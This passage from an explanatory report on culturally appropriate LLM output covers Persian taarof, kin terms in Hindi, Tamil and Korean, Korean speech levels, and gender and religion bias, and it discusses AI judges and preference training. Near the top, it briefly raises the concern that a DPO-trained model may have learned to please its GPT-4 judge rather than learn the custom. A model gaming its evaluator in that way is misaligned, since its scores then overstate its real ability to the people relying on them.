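DPO brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model also improved slightly in scenarios where taarof was out of place, so it had not just learned to refuse everything. However, there were only 27 of these scenarios, and the improvement from DPO amounts to two more correct replies.

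This is encouraging for comparisons that state the roles, since DPO trains on comparisons and these scenarios included the roles. But GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-4 rates highly. The experiment also had no version with the same pairs of replies but without the roles. If that version had worked equally well, it would show that the model had learned a general habit of refusing offers and playing down compliments, rather than a response to rank.

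### Choosing the right word and writing it

Many benchmarks, including BanglaSocialBench, ask a model to choose an answer from a list. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested whether models that can choose the right kin term can also write it. Its benchmark covers 25 family relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The model writes a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to a relative, whom the prompt describes either vaguely ("my uncle") or exactly ("my father's elder brother").

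The five models included two from 2026, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. With exact relationships, each model wrote 462 messages. Two models also answered four-option multiple-choice questions about the same relationships.

| Model | Wrote an accepted term | Chose the correct term |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.3% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.7% | – |
| Sarvam-M | 40.5% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2% | 77.9% |

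GPT-OSS-120B left two multiple-choice questions blank. It got 90.67% of the other 75 right, but wrote an accepted term in only 36.00% of its messages about the same relationships.

Exact descriptions seem to have helped, but it is hard to say how much. Across the five models, an accepted term appeared in 44% of messages when the prompt gave the exact relationship and 33% when the prompt was vague. The scoring was unfair to the vague prompts because it accepted only one relative's term each time. If a prompt said "uncle" and the scorer expected *tau*, a message with *chacha* failed, and so did a sensible question about which uncle the user meant. Pardasani and Singh therefore left the vague prompts out of their main results.

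In just over half of the failures with exact relationships, the message contained a different kin term from the benchmark's list. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother in a message to a mother's mother. In Hindi, the models were on average 43 points more accurate for relatives on the father's side, but the gap was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 3 for GLM-5.1.

Other failures had little to do with kinship. Llama 3.3 wrote all 162 of its Korean messages without the Korean alphabet, so they all failed. Some of the scoring was also too strict. The benchmark required *oe-halmeoni* for a mother's mother, but many Koreans call her just *halmeoni* when they talk to her, so a birthday greeting could naturally begin that way.

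The multiple-choice questions were often easier than they looked. They showed the correct word, so the model did not have to recall or spell it, and some wrong options were easy to rule out. One Tamil question asked for the word for a father's younger brother and offered three terms for women alongside the right answer, though GPT-OSS-120B still got it wrong. A Bangla question about hospitality described a guest who politely refuses food, and one wrong option was to feel happy that the food would not go to waste.

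The gap between 90.67% and 36.00% is therefore partly due to the difference between the two kinds of test, so it does not prove that GPT-OSS-120B knew nine tenths of the terms and failed to use them. The gap still shows that a high multiple-choice score is poor evidence that a model can write an appropriate message.

An AI judge does choose between given options, as these questions require. But a score like 90.67% would overstate how well it judges comparison items, because the drafts in an item can be much more alike than the options in these questions. A fairer test would give the judge two greetings that are identical except that one says *tau* and the other *chacha*.

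Human raters can also teach a model less by comparing its drafts when the model writes poorly. Suppose a model writes the right kin term 36% of the time and produces two independent drafts. At least one draft will be right in 1 − 0.64² = 59% of items. In the other 41%, both drafts use a wrong term, so raters cannot show the model the right one by choosing between them. The share of items with two wrong drafts is probably higher in practice, because a model that does not know a term will tend to get it wrong both times. Developers may need to write some of the correct drafts themselves.

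### Checking an AI judge's grammar

An AI judge can also fail because it cannot tell two registers apart. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Korean in-car assistants that were told to use one of three speech levels: intimate (*hae*), ordinary polite (*haeyo*) or formal (*hapsyo*). AI judges then decided whether the replies kept to the assigned level. Their agreement with human annotators was only 0.69, largely because they confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*.

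The researchers added a simple check before the judges' verdict:

1. A small AI model splits the reply into sentences.
2. The check compares the ending of each sentence with the required speech level.
3. If any sentence has the wrong ending, the reply fails immediately.
4. If all the endings fit, three AI judges read the reply in context and take a majority vote.

Agreement with people rose to 0.94. The improvement was largest for formal *hapsyo*, where GPT-5-mini's agreement rose by 52 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 19 and DeepSeek V3.1's by 9.

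Jeong and colleagues tested eleven AI assistants, six of them from Korean developers. Like the judges, the assistants often mixed up *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, even when they stayed polite. An unaided AI judge would therefore be likely to miss these errors.

The check solves only part of the problem for our Saturday message. The instructions named a speech level rather than describing a relationship, so neither the assistants nor the judges had to work out that Minsu should write formally to Mr Kang. A complete judge would first decide which levels suit the relationship and then check the endings. The taarof results suggest keeping these steps separate. When GPT-4 judged taarof, it agreed with people 94% of the time, but it was given the expected behaviour and did not have to know the custom.

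A strict check of endings would also reject some good replies. A drafted message and the assistant's own words to the user may need different endings, so the check has to separate them. Korean speakers also mix *haeyo* and *hapsyo* in one conversation. An employee might do this naturally with his boss, though a car company may not want it from its assistant. The check also doesn't cover respect for a person mentioned in the message, because the sentence ending doesn't show it.

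### Stereotypes that come with the roles

Descriptions of people can also lead a model to rely on stereotypes. Gohari Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the user's gender. Taarof required the same reply for both, but GPT-4o gave it to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. The other three models also scored higher with women, though not significantly.

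Some of this may reflect real behaviour, since earlier research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women. But the models' explanations point to stereotypes. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner because her friend paid last time. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but added that it is customary for the man to cover the meal, although nothing in the scenario indicated that the model's character was a man.

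The judge could count that reply as correct because it insists on paying, but a woman who received it might find the reason insulting. Some non-Iranian participants also explained their replies with rules about what men should do, so human raters from outside the culture might not object to such a reason. Raters should judge the reason a draft gives as well as the action. Developers should include some pairs in which the gender changes but the better draft stays the same.

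The Bangla benchmark shows a similar problem with religion. Bengali Hindus usually call a father's sister *pishi*, while Bengali Muslims call her *fupu*. Sijan and colleagues sometimes stated a person's religion and sometimes implied it with a name, such as Arnab Roy, which is typically Hindu. They also asked questions without a list of options. Each of the twelve models used a term from the wrong community between 24 and 65 times, and eleven made most of their errors in one direction.

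The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these errors. Its main text describes Muslim terms used for Hindus, but the notes to its detailed counts define the larger group of errors as Hindu terms used for Muslims. Either way, the models favoured one community's words. A wrong kin term can suggest that the writer has mistaken the family's religion, even if it is respectful and correct about the family tree. A developer could reduce the risk by letting the asker supply the word his family uses, which is safer than guessing his religion from his name.

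Writers in Hindi and Bengali (Bangla) also have to choose how much respect to show the people they write about. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi with respect and *vaha chikitsak hai* without it. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice in 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. GPT-4o labeled the opening paragraphs, and its labels matched those of native speakers for 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one.

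Honorifics appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi articles. In Bengali, they appeared in about 88% of articles on men and 85% of those on women. In Hindi, the figures were 82% for men and only 68% for women. Hindi articles were still more likely to use plain forms for women after a statistical model accounted for age, fame and other traits. The article on Malala Yousafzai, for example, uses honorific forms in Bengali and plain forms in Hindi. Writers in both languages were also less likely to use honorifics for people from other cultures.

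AI models that learn from such text could pick up the same habits. Mukherjee and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, to write or translate text about 1,000 people and other beings. The models' preferences differed from Wikipedia's and varied with the task, the language and the subject's traits, so a developer cannot predict a model's bias from Wikipedia alone.

Stating the referent's role makes this bias easier to test. Suppose an asker wants a Hindi message telling a colleague that the head of their department, Dr Sharma, will visit on Saturday. The developer can write two versions of the scenario that differ only in whether Dr Sharma is a man or a woman. If the model uses honorific forms only for the man, it is treating gender as if it were rank.
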